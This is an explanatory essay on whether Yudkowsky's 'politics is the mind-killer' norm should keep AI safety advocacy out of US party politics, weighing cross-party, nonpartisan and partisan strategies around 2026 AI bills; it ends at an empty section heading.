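# Partisan politics and AI safety advocacy: does "politics is the mind-killer" apply to AI governance?

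## What the 2007 essay said, and the terms of the argument

The slogan "politics is the mind-killer" comes from a short 2007 essay of the same name by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that people reason badly once a question has political sides, and advised writers to keep partisan examples out of discussions about other things. Many of the people who absorbed that advice later took up AI safety advocacy, meaning efforts to win laws or policies that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Because this work depends on legislatures, which parties run, advocates disagree about whether and how the warning applies to them. Some would keep the cause out of party politics altogether, while others would choose a party. A third group favors a cross-party strategy, which means seeking sponsors, votes and candidates in both parties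 while staying attached to neither.

The disagreement becomes practical when a bill has sponsors from only one side. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban "superintelligence". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and systems with "precursor" traits such as the capacity to deceive humans. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that the bill's backers saw it as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress.

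If advocates who fear superintelligence endorsed the ban, they would reward Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, but they might also persuade Republicans that AI safety is their opponents' cause. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit but asked for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

Holding out for a bipartisan bill also risks delay. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described several such bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In the House, one pair of members wanted a mandatory human-activated "kill switch", and another pair had a comprehensive regulation bill. But the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had signaled that the House would do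 nothing on AI before a recess lasting past Election Day. By September 29, Senate negotiations had stalled too, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The essay, step by step

Yudkowsky's essay is roughly 500 words long and opens with an evolutionary explanation. In the environment where human minds evolved, politics determined who lived, who had allies and who found mates. Taking the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. Someone who argues about the minimum wage today still has the same adaptations, although the stakes are far lower. Yudkowsky treats this history as obvious and cites no experiment for it, but his practical point doesn't depend on it. People might reason badly about politics for some other reason, for instance because being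 wrong has almost no consequences for a single voter.

Yudkowsky summarizes the mechanism as "Arguments are soldiers." Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument that favors it and to attack every argument that favors the other side. Admitting that an opponent has a good point feels like betraying their own side. This is a form of what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by its quality. Yudkowsky thinks that even scientists who weigh evidence evenhandedly at work can reason this way about politics. If he is right, technical expertise does not protect AI safety advocates from doing the same.

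Yudkowsky's main example is a standard AI textbook exercise in nonmonotonic reasoning, a kind of inference in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Students are told that all Quakers are pacifists, that no Republicans are pacifists, and that Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and are asked whether Nixon is a pacifist. The two rules give conflicting answers, and the student has to work out how a reasoning system should handle the conflict. Any two categories with clashing rules would serve, and Yudkowsky complains that this pair stirs up political feeling, which distracts readers from the logic, and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suspects that whoever wrote the exercise couldn't resist a dig at Republicans.

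Yudkowsky advises writers making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from contemporary politics if at all possible. If the point is about politics itself, he suggests a remote case, such as Louis XVI during the French Revolution, on which few living readers have a side. Writers whose subject is a current dispute can discuss it, but without insulting a whole party. His example is the attempt to ban evolution from school curricula, which he would have writers criticize without blaming the Republican Party as a whole, because some readers are Republicans and may see the culprits as a few rogues.

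He then adds that it doesn't matter whether the party really is at fault. This is the hardest part of the essay to apply to lawmaking. A blogger loses little by leaving a party's name out of a lesson on logic, but when an advocate explains why a bill failed, the most useful fact may be which party blocked it. Later critics of the slogan have raised this kind of objection.

The essay's claim is also narrower than its title suggests. Yudkowsky writes that he is not asking people to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view. He calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", but a terrible one for learning or discussing rationality unless everyone involved is already rational. He offers no view on lobbying, voting, campaigning or drafting laws.

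The essay can be read in two ways. The first reading is based on the word "individually". On this reading, a lone person can think clearly about politics, but a movement should be wary of it because a movement is a group of people in discussion, not all of them rational. The second is based on the Nixon example, where the politics was gratuitous. Nobody can take the politics out of a bill in Congress, so on this reading the advice barely applies to legislative work. The second reading seems closer to the text. The first may still be right about movements, but the essay doesn't provide the evidence to support it.

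### What "color politics" meant

Yudkowsky closes the essay by asking readers to discuss issues without "color politics". The term comes from *A Fable of Science and Politics* (2006), a story he had posted two months earlier. The colors are those of the Blues and the Greens, supporters of rival chariot-racing teams in the Roman Empire who murdered one another in riots and ambushes. According to LessWrong's *Blues and Greens*, the teams "differed in nothing but the team colors".

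In the fable, the two factions survive in a society that has lived underground for generations and knows the sky only from fragmentary legends. The legends call the sky "cerulean", which some people take to mean blue and others green. Blues want taxes on income and stricter marriage laws, and believe that the Earth is spherical and at the center of the universe. Greens want taxes on sales and easier divorce, and believe that the Earth is flat and circles a sun. The tax policies have no logical connection to the beliefs about the Earth, yet hardly anyone combines Blue and Green positions.

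Yudkowsky then tells six versions of the discovery of a passage to the surface, each with a different explorer. Aditya, a Blue, sees the discovery as a weapon against the Greens and declares the truce over. Barron, a Green, screams at the sky for being the enemy's color. Charles, a Blue professor who has always taught that both views deserve equal respect, decides to block off the passage so nobody else will see. Daria concludes that she must now become a Blue and lose her friends. Eddin laughs at the waste of it all. Ferris remarks, "Oh, so that's what color it is," and goes exploring.

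In color politics, people's answers to a question of fact mark which side they belong to, so whichever answer is right counts as a victory for somebody. Many AI safety questions could go that way, such as whether a given model can help a novice build a biological weapon. Charles, the moderate in the story, hides a true fact to keep peace between the factions. An advocate who softened a finding to look neutral between the parties would be making the same mistake.

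A second companion piece, Yudkowsky's *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007), separates questions of fact from choices of policy. Life on Earth either arose by natural selection or it didn't, so the evidence should mostly favor one answer, but a policy with many consequences will normally have both good and bad ones. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops where people could buy banned products. Yudkowsky replied that some poor, honest mother of five would buy a sulfuric acid drink for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a prediction, and was surprised when people took it for an argument in favor of regulation. A supporter of the shops can grant that the woman will die and won't deserve it, and still want the shops open after weighing the harms and benefits. A partisan instead denies the harm, since under the soldier rule every drawback of a favored policy is an enemy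 soldier.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to regulation in general in *Blue or Green on Regulation?*, a post from March 2007. According to the summaries in LessWrong's rerun of the post, each faction is largely right about the harm the other's policy would do. An unregulated market leaves many people at the mercy of powers they don't understand, and regulators are fallible people with poor incentives. People must therefore estimate, case by case, how much regulation does the least damage. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, he warns against assuming that the wise position is exactly halfway between the two most publicized ones, because a policy's costs or benefits may really be lopsided. On this view, working with both parties doesn't guarantee being right.

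### How a writing tip became a forum norm

Yudkowsky first published these posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They later became founding texts of LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009 and has hosted a large share of the argument about AI risk. More people there knew the essay's title than remembered its advice. In 2012, a member complained in *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer* of "unintentional creep" from the essay's original intent. The phrase was also spreading beyond the forum. That September, a vice president of the libertarian Cato Institute used it in a newspaper column arguing that politics makes people worse, as recorded in the thread *EY “Politics is the Mind Killer” sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*.

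*Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), another LessWrong post, gives a plausible account of how this happened. Its writer finds four claims in the essay: that politics is the mind-killer, that writers should avoid needless political examples, that they should use old examples for general points about politics, and that they should leave out digs at a whole group when discussing current events. Readers remembered only the first. Some took it to mean just that politics was bad, and the site "ended up having a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". A commenter added a social reason, which was that quoting the slogan at a newcomer was politer than telling that person to learn to reason better first.

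LessWrong's reference pages made the norm stricter. The *Mind-killer* entry says the site "tries to avoid particular political disputes", partly because partisans might join to recruit, a concern the 2007 essay doesn't mention.

*Mod Notice about Election Discussion* (2020), posted on January 29 at the start of a presidential election year, shows how moderators applied the norm. They announced that they might remove election posts from the home page, the recent discussion feed and the list of all posts. Members could still write such posts on their personal blogs within the site, and other members could subscribe to them. The moderators argued that political examples make it harder for people to agree on the abstract point. They also argued that political threads attract people who care somewhat more about politics, who then attract people who care more still, and that members who dislike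 politics or fear for their reputations leave. They conceded that the norm had become "a bit more expansive" than the essay.

Two of those reasons concern who joins a forum much more than how people think. They could justify keeping discussion of elections off a forum even if every member reasoned perfectly well about them, but they give no reason to keep AI safety out of a legislature, where partisans are already present.

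LessWrong never banned political discussion. Its *Frontpage posting and commenting guidelines* (2017) asked members to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page, but did not restrict them on personal blogs. The more recent *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* tells members to read a set of posts before discussing politics there, and moderators still don't promote news-driven political posts to the front page.

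### Three different claims

People who apply the slogan to AI legislation may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The essay's central claim, about thinking, is that people judge evidence worse once they see a question as a contest between political sides. This applies to advocates as much as to the public, since an advocate who has joined a side may fail to notice that the side's bill is bad. Psychologists have run many experiments on political bias, but they disagree about how to interpret the results.

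The claim about audiences is that partisan examples and attacks drive away readers on the side attacked. It also appears in the essay, in the Nixon example and the advice about evolution in schools. It could be true even if partisanship harmed no one's reasoning. A Republican congressional aide who stops reading a report after a gibe at Republicans may be drawing a sensible conclusion about its author.

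The claim about lawmaking is that lasting laws are harder to pass for a cause identified with one party. Yudkowsky does not make this claim in the essay; later writers added it. It rests on vote counts and changes of government rather than psychology, so it could hold even if everyone reasoned calmly. If one party won often enough to pass the law and keep it, the claim could fail, even in a country of fanatics.

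Someone can therefore accept that party loyalty damages judgment and still join a party because they think only its members will vote for the bill. A person who doubts that loyalty has this effect might still stay out of party politics, since a bill usually needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate.

### The American rules behind the third claim

Democrats, on the left, and Republicans, on the right, hold nearly every seat in American legislatures. Power often passes between them, so a cause with supporters in only one party is likely to have long periods with few supporters in office. But party discipline is looser than in most parliamentary systems, so members can write bills with opponents, as Hawley and Blumenthal did.

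A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. The House decides by simple majority, but the Senate's rules for ending debate mean that most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. A party with 53 seats needs at least seven votes from the other side. Some budget measures can pass with a bare majority, but a safety rule for AI companies would not easily qualify as one. Solender notes that cooperation between the parties tends to revive in crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed in the wake of the COVID pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

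The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A veto can therefore still block a bill that passes the Senate with only 60 votes. In September 2026, President Donald Trump, a Republican, dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

Each of the 50 states also has its own legislature and a governor with a veto, and a state can regulate AI when Congress does not. Where one party controls a state government, it can pass a law without any votes from the other, so the claim about lawmaking is weaker there. But state laws are vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Advocates who want Congress to act therefore also have reason to fear a mild federal law, which could override stricter state ones.

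A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(3) charity, named for the section of the tax code that covers it, can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it must keep lobbying to a limited part of its work and may not support or oppose any candidate for office. A 501(c)(4) group cannot offer the deduction, but it may lobby without limit and may back candidates as long as election work is not its main activity.

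The law therefore requires a 501(c)(3) charity to stay out of elections, whatever its staff think of Yudkowsky's essay, but lets it choose whether to support a one-party bill. It could endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, within its lobbying limits, but it could not ask anyone to vote for Casar.

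## The case for keeping AI safety out of party politics

Most advocates who want to keep AI safety out of party politics still want laws on it, and they think a tie to one party would make those laws harder to pass and easier to repeal. Many also worry that advocates who join a side will stop noticing when that side is wrong.

A law can take years to pass and implement, and control of Congress and the White House can change in that time, so advocates can't know which party will hold power when they need votes or when an agency writes the detailed rules. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, who headed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that a bill with massive support in May 2025 might lead to working regulations by October 2027. AI safety had no such support, and building it could push the date to 2030.

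Government interest in AI safety has already fallen sharply once. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, the "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone lists changes of government as only one possible cause, alongside competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. The episode is a warning that political support can disappear, but only weak evidence that party ties were the cause.

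### Required politics and "hobby politics"

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, begins with an imaginary astronomer who finds that an asteroid has even odds of striking Earth in 2035. She gives television interviews, testifies before Congress and sets up an institute for deflecting asteroids. She also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how real the asteroid threat is if she has attention to spare for zoning, and they will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

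The essay is aimed at AI safety figures who believe AI is the century's biggest threat to humanity and who also comment in public on housing, campus culture and unrelated foreign affairs. It calls the idea that they should avoid politics stupid, because "AI safety is politics". Nobody can ask governments to regulate computing power, impose liability on the world's richest companies and sign treaties with rivals while staying out of politics. The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, which the mission requires, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. It argues that hobby politics uses up credibility with people who don't already agree, and that the whole movement shares this credibility, so one person's posts about immigration can damage everyone's.

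This extends the claim about audiences from a single text to a person's whole public record. Yudkowsky asked writers to leave needless politics out of an example, and the asteroid essay asks them to leave it out of their Twitter accounts too. That is a difficult request for a community that, as the essay admits, loves to argue.

The author argues that AI safety could split along party lines even though nobody wants to die. Climate campaigners had an equally universal message, and their issue split anyway, partly because the industries under threat worked to make it look left-wing and partly because activists took up other left-wing causes. The author therefore calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium", which lasts only while somebody works to maintain it, and thinks AI safety is already starting to look left-wing.

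Three rules follow from this argument. Safety organizations should be formally nonpartisan, with no institutional opinions on other subjects and no endorsements, "except for perhaps AI-safety-related ones". The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes private. The movement should also cultivate champions on both the left and the right. In the comments, the author names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who take concerns about AI seriously, and notes that Republicans will hold the presidency until after the 2028 election whatever happens in Congress.

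The exception in the essay's first rule leaves room for a good deal of electoral work, because a candidate whom a group endorses for supporting AI safety still belongs to a party. The third rule is already a cross-party strategy.

The line between required and hobby politics is also hard to draw in the cases that matter most. A reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argued that AI is most likely to kill everyone by first producing a dictatorship, which then turns into something worse. If so, being wary of concentrated power is part of the mission, and opposing a president who seems to be gathering too much power is harder to classify as a hobby than zoning is. But an advocate who treats that opposition as required politics will look partisan to the president's supporters.

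### Co-sponsors from both parties

Green-Lowe's more concrete test is whether a bill has co-sponsors from both parties, which advocates should insist on before endorsing it. In the same post, Green-Lowe advises advocates to check open letters for insults to either party before signing, and to hire from whichever party their office lacks so that, for example, a Republican colleague can say whether a draft sounds neutral to Republicans. Green-Lowe thinks most people can learn to sound neutral with about four hours of training, much of it on not comparing AI to global warming and COVID at work, and that anyone too partisan to learn this should stay away from public advocacy.

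The rule came up in an argument about President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. A commenter on the post said that advocates had simply taken technocratic ideas to the people in power, and that Biden's adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to something previously neutral. Green-Lowe replied that the mistake was using an executive order, which is never bipartisan, and that advocates should first have found Republicans willing to endorse the policy on the record. Another commenter doubted that the opposition would last. Green-Lowe had also found Republican staffers in 2025 who were open to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. They seem to have been waiting for a party cue, meaning information about which party or leader supports a position. Such cues can change, so the damage may be less permanent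 than the first commenter feared.

Anyone can check whether a bill meets the co-sponsor rule, so the rule is harder to bend than a general promise to be fair. But it also lets either party veto what advocates endorse. Advocates following the rule could not support the Sanders–Casar ban even if they thought it was the best bill available, but they could support the same text if a single Republican co-sponsored it.

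The veto does the most harm if time is short. The first commenter noted that many people expected Congress to do nothing significant soon, which made executive action attractive. Green-Lowe proposed having a bill ready for a crisis and accepting a legislator's refusal in the meantime, because going around Congress would backfire. Green-Lowe also thought Biden's order achieved too little to justify bypassing Congress. It would have required companies to report safety test results, but a company could report that a model seemed risky and then release it anyway. Stronger measures would have needed later laws, which acting alone made harder to pass. Even so, Green-Lowe would not stop someone who was confident that working with one party wouldn't backfire.

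Other advocates hope to prevent a party split by settling as much as possible before the parties take an interest. They borrow a distinction from political science between times when a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles an issue in technical terms and makes small changes, and times when the issue becomes a partisan fight and policy can change abruptly. To keep AI safety out of such fights, these advocates would hold expert forums and yearly bipartisan briefings, promote standard tests of AI models, and give journalists of different political leanings early access to findings. They would also create a confidential database where AI companies report incidents, as airlines do.

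A confidential database is meant to help people share the same facts, in the hope that they will be less drawn to partisan stories. This may work for experts, but it would do little to stop such stories from spreading among voters, who could not see the database.

The same advocates recommend staying neutral toward AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased models, because many people see it as left-wing. But *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes signs that AI ethicists increasingly share safety concerns, and treats a united front between the two groups as good news.

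### If opponents polarize the issue anyway

Careful advocates can't stop other people from turning AI safety into a party issue. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at just four companies (Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon) and concluded that no serious bill would escape their notice. A bill will meet opposition whenever it is introduced, so delay doesn't reduce the opposition, and someone will find a plausible way to attack any strategy.

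Green-Lowe meant this as an argument against waiting, but it also limits what neutrality can achieve. Both Green-Lowe and the asteroid essay accept that limit. The essay argues that hostile actors are the reason discipline matters, since advocates should not hand them "ammunition for free". Green-Lowe wants arguments and alliances strong enough to withstand the attacks, and cites the Affordable Care Act and President George W. Bush's tax cuts as laws that survived years of them. The Affordable Care Act is an awkward example for the nonpartisan case, because it has lasted despite passing without a single Republican vote.

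Observers disagree about how much depends on the advocates' own conduct. When the Pentagon attacked the AI company Anthropic as "woke", Max Winga, who urges AI experts to keep out of partisan fights, called the attack a symptom of experts straying into partisan politics. Anton Leicht's *Seductive Salience* argues instead that politicians who see an issue growing attach it to whatever they already campaign on. On this account, Sanders, a critic of capitalism, calls for a pause, Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, attacks the AI labs, and Pete Hegseth, a "culture warrior" who runs the Pentagon, goes after Anthropic. If Leicht is right, it would have made little difference if experts had stayed out of partisan politics.

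### Advocacy and honest thinking

Another argument for caution concerns the effect of advocacy on the advocates. A critic raised it in 2022 in response to Akash's *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, which proposed moving many people out of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would instead try to slow the approach of dangerous AI, largely through outreach to AI researchers and coordination among companies. The critic replied that a community that spent most of its time on something close to political advocacy would "very quickly go insane".

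The critic argued that people who spend their first years in the field persuading others are badly placed to examine the ideas honestly. In the critic's view, seeking power also tempts them to exaggerate or lie, which drives away people of integrity and muddles the concepts that researchers need. Advocates also reshape arguments to suit their audience, and the critic thought that attempts to present alignment in the usual form of a machine-learning paper had already left many readers confused about what makes an AI safe. The critic also argued that a movement with billions of dollars and thousands of bright young people attracts outsiders who want to redirect both, so its members learn to distrust one another.

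Someone asked why the movement couldn't give up a little integrity while the world was at stake and restore it afterward. The critic answered that people who reason slightly worse also care slightly less about reasoning well, which makes the next compromise easier.

These are one person's predictions, and they apply to every kind of persuasion. A lobbyist who flatters both parties faces the same temptations as one who flatters only Democrats. The argument therefore supports limiting how many people do advocacy more than it supports staying neutral between parties. The critic more or less agreed, and considered "buying time" one of the best uses of their own time. They objected mainly to sending the whole community to do it. Another participant accepted most of the warning but said that the outcome depends on more than technical work and that inexperienced people have to start somewhere.

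Avoiding politics can damage judgment too. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues this about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps heavily with AI safety. Its members tend to defer to senior figures, so when those figures never discuss politicians in public, newcomers conclude that politics doesn't matter much. EA organizations do almost no political analysis and publish none of it, so others can't build on it. The piece says that spending cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, surprised most of the community, although they were probably the decade's biggest event in global health.

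The author still thinks most of the community should stay nonpartisan, but proposes that some people name politicians and analyze them openly, and that advocacy movements include committed partisans on both sides, as corporate lobbies do. The author expects politicians to listen more readily to people who are also their allies on other causes.

This contradicts the asteroid essay, which advises those people to keep their other causes private. Its author argues in the comments that every unrelated opinion pushes some listeners away "for no real benefit" to the main cause. But a Republican senator's trust in a fellow conservative would be a real benefit. Neither author offers data on which effect is larger. The answer may depend on the job, since a lobbyist who meets only Republicans has less to lose from being a known conservative than a scientist who speaks for the whole field on television.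 The loss of political knowledge is easier to fix, because an organization can study politicians without posting about them.

### Keeping AI safety out of the spotlight

Leicht would go further than neutral conduct and keep the salience of AI safety (how much attention voters and politicians give it) low. Leicht argues that it is hard to see what AI has caused, because its benefits are spread thinly through the economy and some of its worst risks may give little warning. Leicht therefore expects that once voters start paying attention to AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment from any source. Politicians will then use AI to make points about the economy or the culture, and a bill's fate will depend more on the public mood than on what the bill does.

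Relying on public pressure is tolerable where a rough answer will do. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass without it, and it also works well for blocking proposals. The people who defeated a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws agreed on little besides their opposition to it. But Leicht thinks rules for the most advanced models need precision, because a clumsy law might lead companies to keep their strongest systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. Leicht wants experts on both sides to reach a compromise early, and political donors to encourage politicians to talk about other issues in the meantime.

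Some people who accept this advice think the parties will split over AI safety by 2028 whatever advocates do. They want to delay the split so that bills can pass while few voters are watching, because they believe the parties cooperate more easily then.

The same outlook led Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), to oppose a mass movement. The right policies keep changing as the technology does, and a large movement can't easily change its demands. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would have been useless by 2025. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether a policy works, but no similar number tracks the risk of extinction. More popular grievances would probably take over, and these vary widely. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement* mentions Hollywood writers on strike over AI, towns fighting data centers and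 researchers who write reports on the singularity. Leicht also fears that officials would dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured by donors, and would hold the protesters' excesses against the experts. Leicht prefers narrower groups such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

The essay about the astronomer and the asteroid objects to the posts on zoning but not to her going on television. Leicht's advice, by contrast, would have her brief senators and avoid the cameras. People who agree completely about staying out of party politics can still disagree about whether to seek publicity.

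*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* is a debate between two LessWrong members, habryka and OliviaJ, about AI safety's history of staying quiet. According to habryka, people in AI governance had for about five years been the loudest in telling others to speak less about extinction in public, and policy began to move only when some people ignored them and published open letters and articles. habryka thought the field could have warned the public at least a year earlier, but conceded that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT. OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, was not convinced that earlier warnings would have escaped ridicule. She had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk.

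They also discussed a subtler risk, that officials who hear only about balancing innovation and safety may never grasp how worried the speaker is. Policy advocates often talk this way, and OliviaJ observed that it doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone might die. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* criticizes the related habit of stating a weaker claim than one believes in the hope of making the real one acceptable later. Leicht's proposal doesn't require this, since an advocate can answer questions frankly without running a publicity campaign, but an advocate whose plan depends on voters not paying attention still has a reason to give dull answers.

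The democratic objection is that people have a right to know about a danger to their lives and to act on it. Leicht admits to losing sleep over this, but replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first, at least until the next presidential election, and that voters can then judge the result. Green-Lowe expects that if experts kept quiet for years about a tragedy they saw coming, the public would instead ask why it should listen to anyone so heartless.

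Many advocates have already chosen publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a shift toward social video, with the British nonprofit ControlAI paying popular creators to make videos about AI risk. One collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. Going quiet again might not calm people who are already alarmed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that one violent attack, which AI safety groups condemned, may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action.

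Leicht concedes that if AI companies refuse every compromise, advocates of regulation act rationally when they try to make AI a bigger issue for voters. Leicht warns companies that a few more months without rules could lead to much worse rules later. So the case for keeping quiet depends heavily on whether the companies will accept meaningful limits while few voters are watching. It also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who expects quiet negotiation to end in disaster has little to lose from a volatile public fight, and Leicht acknowledges that people with that view will take whatever progress they can get.

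## The case for taking a side

Advocates who expect quiet negotiation to fail need allies who can pressure Congress. Some would ally openly with a party, usually the Democrats, and others with a popular movement against the AI industry. They give four main reasons, each independent of the others. They say Yudkowsky's slogan keeps people from thinking about an important subject. Neutrality becomes false balance when one party is more wrong than the other. AI now worries so many voters that the parties will split over it whatever advocates do. A party that voters trust on an issue has a reason to work hard on it.

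### Complaints about the slogan

In *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer*, a LessWrong member complained that Yudkowsky's advice had grown into something broader, and asked only that the forum relax the norm somewhat and perhaps set aside a thread for politics. The replies show how far the norm had spread by 2012. One member wrote that a vocal part of the forum objected to discussions of feminism, the purpose of juries, and democracy versus authoritarianism, which made some real problems very difficult to discuss. Another asked what rational people should have done in Germany in 1930 if political argument was off limits.

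Others defended the taboo. One expected that members who argued about politics would start to see one another as Blues and Greens, and would keep doing so when they discussed every other topic. Another reported that political discussion had done more harm than good at LessWrong meetups in Melbourne.

Many people outside LessWrong first met "politics is the mind-killer" as a put-down. In *Politics is hard mode*, one person says that newcomers usually see the phrase "thrown out in comment threads" before they read the original essay. Another, Andrew Mahone, calls this use "a faux-rationalist version" of saying that one doesn't bother with politics. The post's title offers a replacement slogan that compares politics to a game's hardest setting, which players should expect to find difficult but may still have good reason to attempt.

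One effective altruist who wants the movement to pay more attention to politics suspects that the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" convinced many members that it wasn't worth trying to reason about such an emotional subject. Donors now fund very little research that depends on judging politicians, and people who avoid campaigns lose a common route to jobs in the next administration.

A LessWrong member argued that a commitment to keeping things from getting "too political" is also a commitment to having no impact. Another suggested rewording "politics is the mind-killer" to describe politics as a domain where people often try to kill one another's minds. The new wording changes the advice, because stepping back may be wise when the main danger is one's own bias, but it leaves opponents unanswered when they are misleading the public.

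None of this is a reason to prefer one party. The criticism is effective against people who cite the slogan as a reason to ignore politics, but much less so against those who follow politics closely and have chosen to stay neutral.

### When one party is more wrong

A stronger reason to choose a party is that the two may not deserve equal treatment. Yudkowsky himself warned against assuming that the wise policy lies halfway between the most publicized ones. In the comments on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, one reader argued that the left had already settled on avoiding AI, refusing to help build it and regulating it as much as possible. The reader saw nothing comparable on the right, where, in their view, talk of beating China mainly promoted an arms race. Courting the right for the sake of balance seemed "very wrong" to this reader, and one of the community's biggest missed opportunities.

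In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes events that support part of this argument. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, which passed the House. After the Senate removed the ban, the White House tried to insert it into a defense bill. When that failed, the White House ordered the Justice Department to target states with their own AI protections. An advocate who told voters that both parties were equally open to regulation would be misleading them.

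But the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so nearly every Republican senator voted against it. The asteroid essay also pointed out that Trump had called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024, and suggested that Republicans could still be persuaded. Yudkowsky had asked writers not to blame a whole party for what might be the work of a few rogues. Separating a party from some of its members helps less when the president is one of the people opposing regulation, but it still describes the Senate vote better than a contest between parties does.

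The left may also be more wrong on a different question. The asteroid essay's author thinks the left's usual view is that AI is "a scam" that doesn't work, which is a poor starting point for an alliance against a technology that might kill everyone. Someone who believes this could support a good bill for a mistaken reason, then lose interest once the scam appeared to be over. Advocates would have to judge each party's grasp of the facts about AI separately from its willingness to regulate. They could report that Republican leaders had blocked a bill and still ask other Republicans to vote for the next one.

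The reader who favored the left also argued that distance from it led safety-minded people to make one of the field's most important choices, which was to join AI companies to work on alignment. In this account, they were "allergic to the left" and so had no "immune system" against commercial motives. The companies they joined ended up racing one another and working with the US government. The reader thought that if these people had belonged to the left, they would have been warier of profit and would have opposed the companies from outside.

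Worry about AI may have helped build the industry. Transformer reports that philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk of extinction to a wide audience, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared this to people "super concerned about climate change" founding the three biggest oil companies.

It is much less clear that party politics had anything to do with it. The asteroid essay's author replied that most people at AI companies are fairly apolitical and like working on interesting technology. Alignment researchers also had a professional reason to go where the most capable models were. Employees can also put pressure on the industry from inside. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million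 donation from Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, after pressure from tech workers.

### Joining before positions harden

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that whichever organized groups take part will shape the legislation. He warned that if the AI safety community refuses to engage in politics, "its concerns will be left out".

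Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, gives a reason for advocates to get involved early. He told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that most voters have an answer on Medicare ready before anyone asks, but that on AI even the questions are "up for grabs". An advocate who joins a party now might persuade it to treat loss of control over AI and lost jobs as parts of the same problem. After a few elections, candidates would have a standard speech on AI, and changing it would be harder.

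This argument depends on the split being unavoidable, and advocates who join a party make it more likely. If there is still time to pass a bill with votes from both parties, those advocates may be giving up that chance. The split also might not follow party lines. In the asteroid essay's comments, another reader noted that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, were almost evenly divided on climate action, and suggested that AI might divide nationalists from internationalists instead. Advocates who had joined a party could then find that many of their opponents belong to it too.

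### Democrats who want to own the issue

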